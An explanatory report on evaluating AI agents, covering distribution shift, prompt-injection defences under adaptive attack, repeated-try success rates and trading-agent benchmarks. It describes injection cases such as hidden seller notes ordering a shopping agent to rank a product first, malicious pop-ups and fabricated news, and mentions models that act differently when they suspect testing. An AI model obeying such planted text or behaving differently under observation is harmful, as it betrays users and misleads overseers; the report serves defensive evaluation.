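A shortcut can also break the relation between accuracy on familiar cases and accuracy elsewhere when nobody is attacking. Suppose dishonest buyers in old refund claims usually sent blurred photographs to hide that nothing was broken. A model that relied more on sharpness would do better on those claims and worse on generated pictures, which are sharp. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases of this kind, where models with higher familiar accuracy did worse elsewhere. Choosing a model by its familiar accuracy would then miss the ones that do best on unfamiliar cases. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues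 (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relation.

Many standard tests show accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar cases rising together, which is puzzling if shortcuts are common. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of these tests leave out the changes that would make a shortcut fail. The tests may also include such cases but hide them in the average. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) investigated this possibility in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, using 1,800 models that look for signs of disease in chest X-rays. Across 71,433 X-rays from an unfamiliar source, the correlation between the models' familiar and unfamiliar accuracy was 0.86.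 The researchers then used a search method to find 55,000 of these X-rays on which the correlation was −0.60. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions, including diseases of the lining of the lungs.

A method that searches for a negative correlation might find one that is only noise. To guard against this, the researchers chose the X-rays using one group of models and measured the correlation on another. Random selections from the same data still showed a strong positive correlation. The size of the subsets with a negative correlation varied considerably, and in a collection of sketches the largest they found was only about 6% of the images. These subsets are useful for thinking about attackers, who also select their cases, but they do not show how a model will perform on typical cases.

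A model can also be better because it was trained on a wider range of material. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) assembled 1,000 correctly labelled images on which models with higher accuracy on a standard test tended to do worse. Models built on CLIP, which was trained on a much broader collection of images and text, did not follow this pattern. Miller and colleagues found that broader training changed the relation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images for wildlife photographs, but not for satellite images. These findings give some reason to expect a large language model to handle edge cases better than a classifier trained only on a shop's old claims.

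Broad training does not help equally on every kind of case. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) further trained language models on a small set of examples to judge how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. One model scored 96.1% on the familiar test, 86.0% on one unfamiliar test and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. After they controlled for accuracy on the familiar test, success on one unfamiliar test did not reliably predict success on another. The study covered only this task and its largest model had 32 billion parameters, so its figures are a poor guide to current agents, but it still gives a good reason to use several unfamiliar tests.

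An operator can reasonably expect a better model to cope better with new cameras or new kinds of customer. The operator has much less reason to expect it to cope better with people who are searching for its mistakes, and should test for that separately before trusting the upgrade.

### Test on later cases

Researchers often shuffle all their data, train a model on one part and test it on the rest. When the data includes attacks, this can put close variants of the test cases into the training data. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured the effect on two programs that detect malicious Android apps. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016 and kept the malicious share at about 10%, in line with estimates for Android apps in general.

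With so few malicious apps, a program could reach 90% accuracy by calling every app harmless. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore used the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged apps that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious apps that a program flags. When the researchers shuffled the data, the two programs scored 0.91 and 0.83. When they trained the programs on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

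Malware comes in families of closely related programs. Shuffling tends to put at least one member of each family into the training data, which makes the others easy to recognise. In real use, new families appear after training has finished.

An unrealistic mix of cases can hide this decline. With 90% malware in both the training and test data, the two programs scored 0.94 and 0.96 even on later apps, but a program that flagged every app would score 0.95 on that test.

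Good and bad cases also need to come from the same period. If all the malicious apps are newer than the harmless ones, a program may learn to recognise functions that Android added later. Similarly, if a shop trained a detector on genuine photographs from 2022 and generated fakes from 2026, it could learn to detect recent phone cameras instead of fakes.

The programs in this study were much simpler than today's agents, but shuffling would leak information to a language model too. Retrained classifiers still need tests ordered by time, because *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study, found that they may not perform consistently.

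### Hold out whole kinds of attack and let attackers adapt

Later data may still consist mostly of old attacks. To learn how the marketplace's agent handles a new one, testers can keep an entire family of attacks, such as every claim with a generated photograph, out of the data used to build the agent and use it only for testing. If the agent adapts through its memory or context, they have to remove the family from there too. They should repeat this with several families, because the models in Boglioni and colleagues' study performed unevenly. Once engineers have used the results to improve the agent, that family no longer counts as new.

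A fixed collection of attacks, however varied, cannot show how an attacker would adapt after seeing the agent's responses. Some testers should therefore know how the defence works and change their methods when an attack fails. They should report the number of attempts, because an attack that succeeds 1% of the time is much more dangerous to an agent that allows 300 tries than to one that locks the account after three. The test should also include legitimate tasks, because an agent that does nothing can look very secure.

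### Test trading agents in more than one market

Trading days in the same market regime are similar, so a test that covers many days may contain little evidence about how an agent handles change. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) gives the example of TradingAgents, a system of cooperating language-model agents with reported Sharpe ratios of 5.60 to 8.21 for three large technology stocks during a rally in early 2024. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the variability of returns, usually annualized. Its standard error is roughly 2 with three months of daily returns, so luck on individual days cannot fully explain such high ratios. The larger problem is that the test covered only one favourable regime, so it does not show how the system would perform in a falling market.

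A language model's training data may also cover the test period. If the data run to 2024, they may include news about which shares rose in 2022, and an apparent forecast could partly be memory. Tools can leak the same information, for example when an agent making a simulated trade finds a misdated document that was written after the trade date. Starting the test period after the training data end avoids the first problem, but switching to a newer model can bring it back. Tests on new kinds of fraud need the same precaution, since the training data may include news reports about them. Leaks from training data are hard to detect afterwards. Boglioni and colleagues tried two methods of checking whether the test sets were in their models' training data, and the results were mostly inconclusive.

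Nguyen and Pham propose five minimum standards for testing trading agents:

- The test period comes after the model's training data end, or the researchers provide an additional test on later data.
- The agent chooses from the shares that were in the index on each date, including companies that later failed.
- The researchers report results for several periods that do not overlap, and how much those results vary.
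- Returns are net of commissions, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the effect of the agent's own trades on the price.
- The test covers several market regimes or deliberately puts the agent under stress.

Nguyen and Pham scored the eight systems in their review that had published trading results. Four met two of these standards, three met one, and FinMem, a single-agent system, met none. The scores are their own assessments of the published work, as they did not run the systems.

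Trading costs alone can erase a good result. Nguyen and Pham estimate that buying and then selling a share costs 0.1% to 0.2% of its value, which can take 25 to 50 percentage points a year off the return of a system that trades daily. FinMem reported a 23% gain on Microsoft shares. When other researchers tested it over a slightly different period and included trading costs, it lost 22%.

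## How well do fixed defences hold against attacks they have not seen?

Most defences published for language models by late 2025 stopped the attacks their designers tested them against but failed once attackers changed their methods. Some newer models do much better, but even when a single attack rarely succeeds, an attacker's chance of success grows with each attempt. Many of the best figures also come from the companies that make the models.

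### What a defence can carry over to a new attack

Suppose sellers hide notes in their product descriptions that tell a shopping agent to list their product first. The marketplace collects 500 of these descriptions and trains two filters on them. Nearly all the notes are in capital letters, and one filter learns to detect capitals. The other learns to detect text that gives the agent orders, which a product description has no reason to do. Both filters do well on the old notes, so a test on those notes would hardly distinguish them. If a seller then writes the same request in lower-case Welsh, the capitals filter misses it, but the orders filter can still catch it.

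The orders filter catches the new note because, like the old ones, it relies on the agent obeying text that it should only read. An attack that works differently would still get through. For example, if a seller falsely writes that a product won a safety award, the description contains no order, and neither filter will catch it.

A filter is more likely to learn what makes a note an attack if its training data is varied. If many of the 500 notes had been in lower case or in other languages, the presence of orders would still have been a good sign of an attack, but capital letters would not. However, designers can vary only the features they think of.

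OpenAI has automated part of this search. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trains to find prompt injections. It earns a reward when it makes a defending model fail. The defending models earn one when they resist the attack and still finish their task, so both sides improve together. OpenAI has used these attacks to train its released models since GPT-5.3. On the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection, where the attack is in the prompt itself and not in a web page or file, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. One type of attack that GPT-Red discovered worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but on Sol less than 10%.

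Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, found almost no improvement from GPT-5.5 to its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported results for both in the system card for its own model Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026. (A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran before releasing a model.) On a fixed set of attacks hidden in material that the agent reads, attackers succeeded within 15 tries 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against Sol. The two companies tested different kinds of injection, so their results don't contradict each other, but they give a reason to doubt that a sixfold improvement against one attacker will carry over to others.

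### Defences that looked nearly perfect

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some relied on extra instructions in the prompt, and others on training a model on many attacks. The designers of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but once attackers adapted to the defences, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The tests differed between defences, so the figures do not show which defence is best.

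A filter in the harness can also look perfect on a fixed test. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues placed two filters between an agent and its tools (*Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025). Both are language models that follow written instructions, so they need no extra training. The input filter removes private details that the user's task does not require from each request to a tool. The output filter removes suspected instructions from the tool's reply before the agent reads it.

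They tried the filters on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 security tests in settings such as banking and travel, using an agent built on GPT-4o:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| Input filter | 18.2% | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| Output filter | 0% | 74.1% | 69.2% |
| Both filters | 0% | 58.4% | 58.6% |

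The output filter stopped every attack, but benign utility, the share of legitimate tasks completed when there is no attack, fell by about nine percentage points. Both utility figures have a margin of error of more than five points, so the true size of the drop is uncertain. Adding the input filter did not improve security on this test, and it lowered utility further because it sometimes removed details that the task needed.

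All 949 tests used the same style of attack, so the zero is weak evidence about other styles. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the output filter reduced attack success from 68.8% to 16.3%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues blame the remaining successes on the scoring, which counts any use of an attacker's tool as a success, even a harmless one. On a third benchmark, attacks designed to be stronger worked less well than the basic versions, probably because they looked more obviously malicious. Bhagwatkar and colleagues concluded that the benchmarks were too easy and that future ones should include attackers who adapt.

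### Fixed, adapted and transferred attacks on web agents

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested the same defences against several kinds of attack, which shows where each one stops working. They made 360 mock web pages based on ten real sites. Each page had an ordinary-looking pop-up, such as a sign-in notice, with a button that led to a harmful address not shown on the screen. An attack succeeded if, before the defence raised an alarm, the agent requested the attacker's file, typed into the attacker's sign-in form or granted a permission.

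Half the pages were for agents that see only a screenshot, and half for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. Both kinds of agent ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The researchers ran each defence three times on every page, or 540 times for each kind of agent.

These are the attack success rates for the agents that saw only screenshots:

| Defence | Older fixed attacks | New fixed attacks | Attacks adapted to the defence | Adapted attacks transferred to Gemma |
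|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 92.0% | – | – |
| WARD-2B, a model that classifies pages as malicious or harmless | 0% | 91.5% | 96.1% | 91.3% |
| SnapGuard, which looks for visual patterns and certain phrases | 17.3% | 24.3% | 78.3% | 95.2% |
| DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task | 32.7% | 60.9% | 88.3% | 94.9% |
| Worked examples of careful behaviour in the agent's context | 0% | 36.9% | 69.8% | 92.0% |

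The columns measure slightly different things. The older attacks come from an earlier benchmark, and their column covers only the agent's first click on 52 download pages. The transferred attacks had already worked against Qwen in at least two of three runs, so high rates are less surprising there.

WARD-2B blocked all the older attacks, in which the pop-up openly states what the attacker wants, but almost none of the new ones, even before anyone had adapted them. SnapGuard did much better on these unadapted attacks, though nearly all its alarms came from a check on the page's visual complexity, which has little to do with whether the page is dangerous. Once attackers could adapt, SnapGuard lost most of its advantage over WARD-2B.

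DeAction is closer to the orders filter in the marketplace example, because it checks whether an action serves the user's task. For agents that received a list of buttons and fields as well as screenshots, adapting the attacks raised their success rate against DeAction only from 70.4% to 74.1%. However, DeAction raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages for those agents, compared with 5 of 60 for agents that saw only screenshots. A shop would have to weigh the protection against the legitimate tasks it interrupts.

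Averaged over all the defences, adapted attacks succeeded about 92% of the time against both kinds of agent. The attacker had at most ten rounds to adapt each page, so a more persistent attacker might succeed more often. When the researchers tried the successful pages on two other models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, without adapting them again, average success rates ranged from 84% to 95%. All three models are small, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the strongest current agents would fail. But the transfer result suggests that an operator may not escape an attack by switching to another model behind the same defence.

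Zhang and colleagues also trained WARD-2B further on their own attack pages. The fixed attacks' success rate fell to 0%, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for agents that saw only screenshots, and to 76.7% for the other agents. The detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. The researchers did not report results against attackers who adapted to the new version, so the 0% applies only to pages like those it was trained on.

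### Do newer models resist unseen attacks better?

Within Anthropic's Opus line, they do. The Opus 5 system card compares the model with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in three settings and gives the number of tries for each. The figures below are for models that reason before acting and have no added safeguards:

| Setting | Tries per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% of tries, 23 of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of tries, 13 of 40 scenarios |
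| Using a computer through its screen | 200 | 7.14% of tries, 7 of 14 scenarios | 0.54% of tries, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 31.5% of tries, 81 of 129 scenarios | 3.70% of tries, 11 of 129 scenarios |

The three tests differed in how new the attacks were to the model and how well they were fitted to it. In the coding test, an automated attacker had practised on earlier models in the same scenarios, so its attacks were transferred from those models. In the computer test, the attacker practised on the test cases themselves. The browser test used attacks by professional testers in settings that Anthropic had kept out of training, so it gives the best evidence of the three about unseen situations.

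No browser attack against Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios with Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on. These safeguards inspect the model's inputs and can block dangerous actions it tries to take. If the scenarios were independent tests, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (3 divided by 129, a standard rule for estimating an upper limit when no successes are seen). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

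A more powerful model is not always more robust. In the same browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of tries against Claude Mythos 5 and in 0.93% against the less powerful Claude Sonnet 5. Scores from different system cards are hard to compare. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. Five months later, an attacker succeeded in 23 of 40 coding scenarios against the newer Opus 4.8. The attacker or the scenarios may well have changed, so the two results do not show that the model got worse.

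A recent release date does not guarantee that a model resists prompt injection. Outside testers have measured some of the models Anthropic has released since Opus 5. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI risks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injections succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and slightly more often against Anthropic's models. The rate was 94.3% for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for another open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

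Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it works closely with the companies it tests. It helped build the fixed set of attacks in Anthropic's system card, and it developed new tests with Nvidia, whose model came last on prompt injection.

Tests can also overstate a model's safety if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

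A buyer who compares models only on single-message jailbreak tests could easily choose the wrong one, because success rates can change substantially when the attacker can adapt during a conversation. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models from five companies with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker could respond to a refusal. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the success rate rose from 2.7% with single messages to 24.7% in conversations for GPT-5.4, and from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, but fell from 64.9% to 30.9% for Amazon's Nova Micro. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) adds that the two rates differed by at least 15 percentage points for more than half the models.

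### Why the number of tries matters

If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk. Reducing the rate to 0.1% helps, but an attacker who can make 1,000 tries still has a 63% chance. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts the success rate of "stronger" injections against GPT-5.6 Sol at about 3.8%, which would give an attacker a 98% chance over 100 independent tries.

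Repeated attacks on a real model are not independent of each other. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which attacks on Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within 10 tries and 63% within 100. If the tries were independent, the success rate would be about 38% within 10 tries and 99% within 100. One likely reason for the difference is that many tries are variants of the same attack and tend to fail together.

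An average can also hide large differences between situations. Suppose one shop in ten has a weakness that attackers can exploit on 10% of tries, and the other nine have none. The average success rate is 1%. If every shop had that rate, an attacker making 100 tries against a randomly chosen shop would have a 63% chance of breaking in. The actual chance is about 10%, because the attacker will almost certainly break into the weak shop but never into the others. Anthropic's computer test had a similar pattern, with Opus 5 failing about 15 times in 2,800 tries, all in the same scenario. If the failures had been independent and equally likely everywhere, attackers would have broken about nine of the 14 scenarios.

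The formula can also understate the defender's risk because it assumes that p stays the same. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next try, as the adapted web pages showed.

### What limited budgets change

A common reply to these results is that real attackers face tighter limits than researchers do. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. Anthropic points out that attackers usually don't know the details of the target system, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. If the marketplace bans an account after three failed attempts, an attacker with a 1% chance per try has about a 3% chance of succeeding before the ban.

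The attacker can open more accounts, but that costs money. Suppose each new account costs £2 and allows three tries. At 1% per try, the attacker needs about 34 accounts on average, or £67, for one success. The attacker would then lose money on a false £50 refund but profit from a £500 one. A fixed defence that fails against unlimited tries can therefore still protect a shop against small frauds. For the same reason, an attack success rate above 90% in an adaptive test does not predict how many real attacks will succeed.

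Bans work less well when attackers can practise elsewhere. OpenAI let GPT-Red rehearse in a simulation before it attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in the company's office. GPT-Red then achieved all three of its goals on the live machine, including cutting the price of an item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. The web pages that Zhang and colleagues transferred between models worked similarly. Failures during practice use up the attacker's computing time, but the target cannot detect them.

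An attacker doesn't always need an account to attempt prompt injection. They can put one hidden instruction on a public page and wait for thousands of agents to read it. If the agents differ, this amounts to many separate attempts, but agents with the same model and defence may nearly all resist the instruction or nearly all obey it. If nearly all obey, the operator may have no early failures to learn from, and a defence that updates itself would receive its first example too late to protect many customers. Limiting what the agent can do without approval would still reduce each customer's losses.

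## How well do trading and commercial agents hold up when markets change?

Language-model trading agents have mostly earned less than an investor who buys the same shares and holds them. Several looked impressive over a few months, but their advantage shrank or vanished when researchers tested them over more years and more shares. The longest tests used models from 2024, so the results are a weak guide to what current models can do. Agents that run small shops have improved, although customers can still talk them into bad deals.

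### Two trading agents over twenty years

FinMem and FinAgent are trading agents whose designers reported strong results over six months. Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) retested both in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* using FINSABER, a system that replays past prices, news and company filings. The agents' model weights stay fixed, but both agents have some means of adapting because they can look back at stored information from earlier days.

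The first test repeated the original one on four shares, from 6 October 2022 to 10 April 2023, with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The comparison is buy-and-hold, which means buying the share on the first day and keeping it. These are the total returns:

| Share | Buy-and-hold | FinMem, as first reported | FinMem, GPT-4o-mini | FinMem, GPT-4o | FinAgent, GPT-4o-mini | FinAgent, GPT-4o |
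|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −20.5% | 61.8% | 19.9% | 5.3% | 29.1% | 27.4% |
| Netflix | 43.1% | 36.4% | 32.5% | 16.2% | 7.5% | 25.7% |
| Amazon | −13.3% | 4.9% | 2.8% | −20.1% | 11.8% | 4.3% |
| Microsoft | 21.2% | 23.3% | −7.1% | 12.8% | 7.4% | 4.8% |

FinMem's original results were not fully reproduced. Its Sharpe ratio on Tesla fell from a reported 2.68 to 0.93 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.40 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o, the larger model, did worse than GPT-4o-mini on three of the four shares.

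All eight repeat runs earned less than buy-and-hold on the two shares that rose, and seven of the eight earned more on the two that fell. An agent that kept much of its money in cash would show a similar pattern even if it couldn't predict prices. Holding cash alone can't explain a gain on Tesla while its price fell, but one share over six months is very little evidence of skill.

Li and colleagues then extended the test to overlapping two-year periods from 2004 to 2024, or as much of that time as each share had existed. On Amazon and Microsoft, buy-and-hold or another simple strategy did at least as well as either agent. Tesla was the only share on which the agents clearly earned more.

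All four companies are famous because they did well, so even a test on twenty years of their prices is biased in the agents' favour. Li and colleagues next drew shares from the companies in the S&P 500 at the start of each year, including some that later left the stock market. One method picked five shares at random, and another picked the five with the strongest recent gains. Each agent traded every chosen share separately for a year, and then the selection was repeated.

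The table gives annual returns, with Sharpe ratios in brackets:

| Test | Buy-and-hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 37.8% (0.63) | 42.2% (0.64) | 59.8% (0.55) |
| Netflix | 23.9% (0.62) | 12.6% (0.29) | 16.8% (−0.51) |
| Random shares (91 in total) | 6.7% (0.32) | −0.1% (−0.25) | 4.5% (0.09) |
| Shares with strong recent gains (84 in total) | 9.9% (0.38) | 3.6% (0.03) | 14.0% (0.10) |

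FinAgent had a good average return on Netflix but a negative Sharpe ratio, probably because both figures are averages over many periods. A few excellent periods can raise the average return while poor ones lower the average Sharpe ratio.

FinAgent also earned more than buy-and-hold on shares that had recently risen, but its returns varied so much that its Sharpe ratio was lower. Li and colleagues estimated its alpha, the part of its return that market movements do not explain, at 6.6%, but the p-value was 0.35, so the result could easily be due to luck. FinMem's alpha was negative, and it spent five to nine times as much on commissions as FinAgent in relative terms.

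ARIMA, a much simpler statistical method that forecasts a price from its own recent changes, did better than either agent. It earned 6.9% a year on the random shares and 13.3% on the recent winners, with Sharpe ratios of 0.26 and 0.54.

The language models probably had an unfair advantage in these tests, since their training data may cover part of the test period. They still trailed, which makes the result more convincing for these two agents. It is weaker evidence about agents built on newer models or with better risk controls.

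### Rising and falling markets

Li and colleagues also sorted the one-year tests by what the S&P 500 did. They called a year rising if the index gained at least 20%, falling if it lost at least 20%, and sideways otherwise. The average Sharpe ratios were:

| | Rising years | Falling years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

Both agents were too cautious when shares rose and took too much risk when shares fell. According to the paper's text, FinAgent halved buy-and-hold's shortfall in falling markets, but the paper's own figures show that FinAgent did worse than buy-and-hold. ARIMA and two simple trading rules had positive Sharpe ratios in all three kinds of year.

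Although the test covers twenty years of data, 2008 appears to be the only falling year by this definition. The index's loss in 2022 was slightly less than the 20% required. The agents' scores for falling markets therefore reflect how they handled one financial crisis. They might rank differently in a slower decline or in a crash followed by a quick recovery.

Some of FinAgent's risk-taking in 2008 may also have come from its instructions, because Li and colleagues ran it with its trader preference set to "aggressive". An operator could change that setting quickly without retraining the model. Knowing when to change it is harder, since an agent that was always cautious would miss even more of the gains in rising years.

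### When doing nothing looks robust

A test can also change the market on purpose. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TraderBench*, gave models six cryptocurrency trading tasks, each with four versions of the same historical prices:

- Clean prices, exactly as they were.
- Noisy prices, with random changes of about 2% and occasional bursts of trading volume.
- Prices with altered trends and false breakouts, where a price seems to leave its usual range and then returns.
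- Manipulated prices, with false signals aimed at popular trading rules, such as buying when a short-term average price rises above a long-term one.

The score, out of 100, combines total return, Sharpe ratio, the share of winning trades and a penalty for the largest fall in the account's value. The paper's abstract counts 13 models, but its main tables list 12, and the figures here are for those 12. Seven of them scored between about 32 and 34 on every version. These are one of the seven and the five that scored higher:

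| Model | Clean | Noisy | Altered trends | Manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 32.9 | 33.8 | 33.5 | 32.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9 | 45.8 | 46.9 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Gemma3-27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |

Researchers often measure robustness as the drop in score when conditions get worse:

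drop = score on clean prices − score on altered prices

An agent that never trades doesn't act on false signals, and its return is zero on every version, so its drop is also zero. An agent that buys on the first day and holds is nearly as insensitive, since its return depends only on the first and last prices. Yuan and colleagues think that the seven models with flat scores did one or the other, and call this robustness through inaction. They infer this from the scores and don't report how many trades each model made, but no other explanation seems to fit as well.

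The marketplace's refund agent could do the same by sending every claim to a member of staff. Its attack success rate would then be zero, however the fake photographs changed, but it would save the shop no work.

Gemma3-27B had the best score on clean prices but lost 28 points when the researchers added noise, probably because it was reacting to small price movements that the noise disguised. It did much better on the last two versions, even though the researchers meant them to be harder. Each model ran only once on six tasks, so luck may explain part of both Gemma's high score and its drop.

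Yuan and colleagues conclude that no model combined high scores on clean prices with little loss under manipulation. That is fair if Gemma's 62.7 is the standard for a high score. But Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 scored about 14 points more than the inactive group on every version, and their scores hardly changed. These models may have ignored false signals, or followed a fixed plan that happened to suit these prices. A record of their trades would help show which.

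When Yuan and colleagues let Qwen3-32B reason at length before answering, its trading score rose by only 0.3 points, while its score for finding financial information rose by 26.

TraderBench tested models on options, which are contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. Traders use them to protect themselves against losses. The models were good at choosing a suitable combination of options and calculating its final profit or loss, but poor at calculating how its value would respond to changes in price, volatility or time. GPT-4o scored 87.8 for profit and loss but only 17.8 for these sensitivities. An agent with this weakness could describe a position as protected and still lose a lot of money when the market moved.

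### False news and false records

Some people also spread false information to move market prices. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested how trading agents respond to fabricated news. They replayed October 2025 for about 100 large US companies in technology and other sectors, with real prices but false news and social media posts. The false reports described invented crises and breakthroughs, timed to fit real dates.

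The two designs tested were an adaptive agent, which chooses which tools to use and when, and a procedural agent, which always goes through the same stages of analysis, decision and trading.

| Agent and information | Return for the month | Largest share of the account in one stock |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, no added news | 7.8% | 39% |
| Adaptive, real news | 11.6% | 80% |
| Adaptive, fabricated news | 5.3% | 77% |
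| Procedural, fabricated news | 5.8% | 19% |

Real news increased the adaptive agent's return but also led it to put up to 80% of the account in one stock. With fabricated news, it still made bets nearly as large and earned less than it had with no news. The agent had no good way to check a dramatic story, and its harness didn't limit how much it could bet on one.

The procedural agent never put more than 19% of the account in one stock. Yan and colleagues attribute its steadiness to this fixed structure and don't think it recognised the false stories. Its 5.8% return is hard to interpret, because it earned only about 1% with accurate information in other experiments. Fabricated news is unlikely to have made it trade better, so the two setups probably differed in some other way, or the agent was lucky.

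A fixed procedure did not protect the agent when the attack changed its records. In another experiment, the procedural agent's software kept reporting that the agent owned shares it had already sold. The agent kept selling them, which meant it was selling borrowed shares that it would have to buy back later. The market rose, and the agent lost 61% of its money.

The same kind of attack raised the adaptive agent's return from 7.8% to 9.8%. The agent's records always showed that it held none of a certain stock, so it kept buying more, and the stock went up. Anyone who judged the agent by its profit would have concluded that it had improved. A simple check in the harness that compares the agent's records with the broker's would probably have caught both errors.

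All of these figures come from a single month and exclude trading costs, and Yan and colleagues do not name the model behind the agents. The figures are therefore more useful for showing how an agent can fail than for estimating how often it will.

### Live tests in more than one market

Live tests use prices as they appear, so models cannot have seen them in training. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models over 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each model managed two simulated accounts, one for cash and shares in 15 large US companies and one for trading on Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy contracts on events such as a recession. A contract's price reflects how likely traders think the event is.

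All 21 models made money on shares, with returns from 1.8% to 6.3%, but only four made money on Polymarket. GPT-4.1 had the highest return on shares and lost 33.7% on Polymarket. Across the models, the correlation between Sharpe ratios in the two markets was close to zero.

Yu and colleagues conclude that success in one market does not carry over to another. They may well be right, but their test could have detected carry-over only if the models differed a lot in skill. With 50 daily returns, an annualised Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 2.2, and the models' ratios on shares ranged only from 0.6 to 2.6. If luck caused most of those differences, the correlation with another market would be near zero even if the models had some lasting skill. With only 21 models, the true correlation could also be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.4.

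It is also hard to credit the models with the gains on shares, because the main results include no buy-and-hold account for comparison. Yu and colleagues tested whether timing mattered by recalculating returns as if each model had acted several days late. Delays reduced returns on Polymarket by about two percentage points, but a two-day delay on shares raised them by only 0.03%. The models' decisions on shares therefore contained little time-sensitive information.

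Every model lost money on 10 October, when Tesla suddenly fell more than 5%, and Amazon and Nvidia more than 4%. Most moved money into cash after the loss, citing the need to protect against volatility. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the least because it was already holding a lot of cash.

Qian, Peng and colleagues (*When Agents Trade*, 2025) ran a similar live test, Agent Market Arena, in August and September 2025. They combined four agent designs with five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and let each combination trade Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, bitcoin and ether. The agents could also bet on a price falling.

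The results of Qian and colleagues do not support their broad claim that agents consistently did better than buy-and-hold. Tesla rose 46.9% during the test, and no agent matched that. The closest was InvestorAgent, a single-agent design, which made 40.8% with GPT-4.1. Its Sharpe ratio was slightly better than that of buy-and-hold, at 6.47 against 6.00. Several agents beat buy-and-hold on BioMarin, which fell 6.9%. As in the FINSABER tests, buy-and-hold was easier to beat on a falling share than on a rising one.

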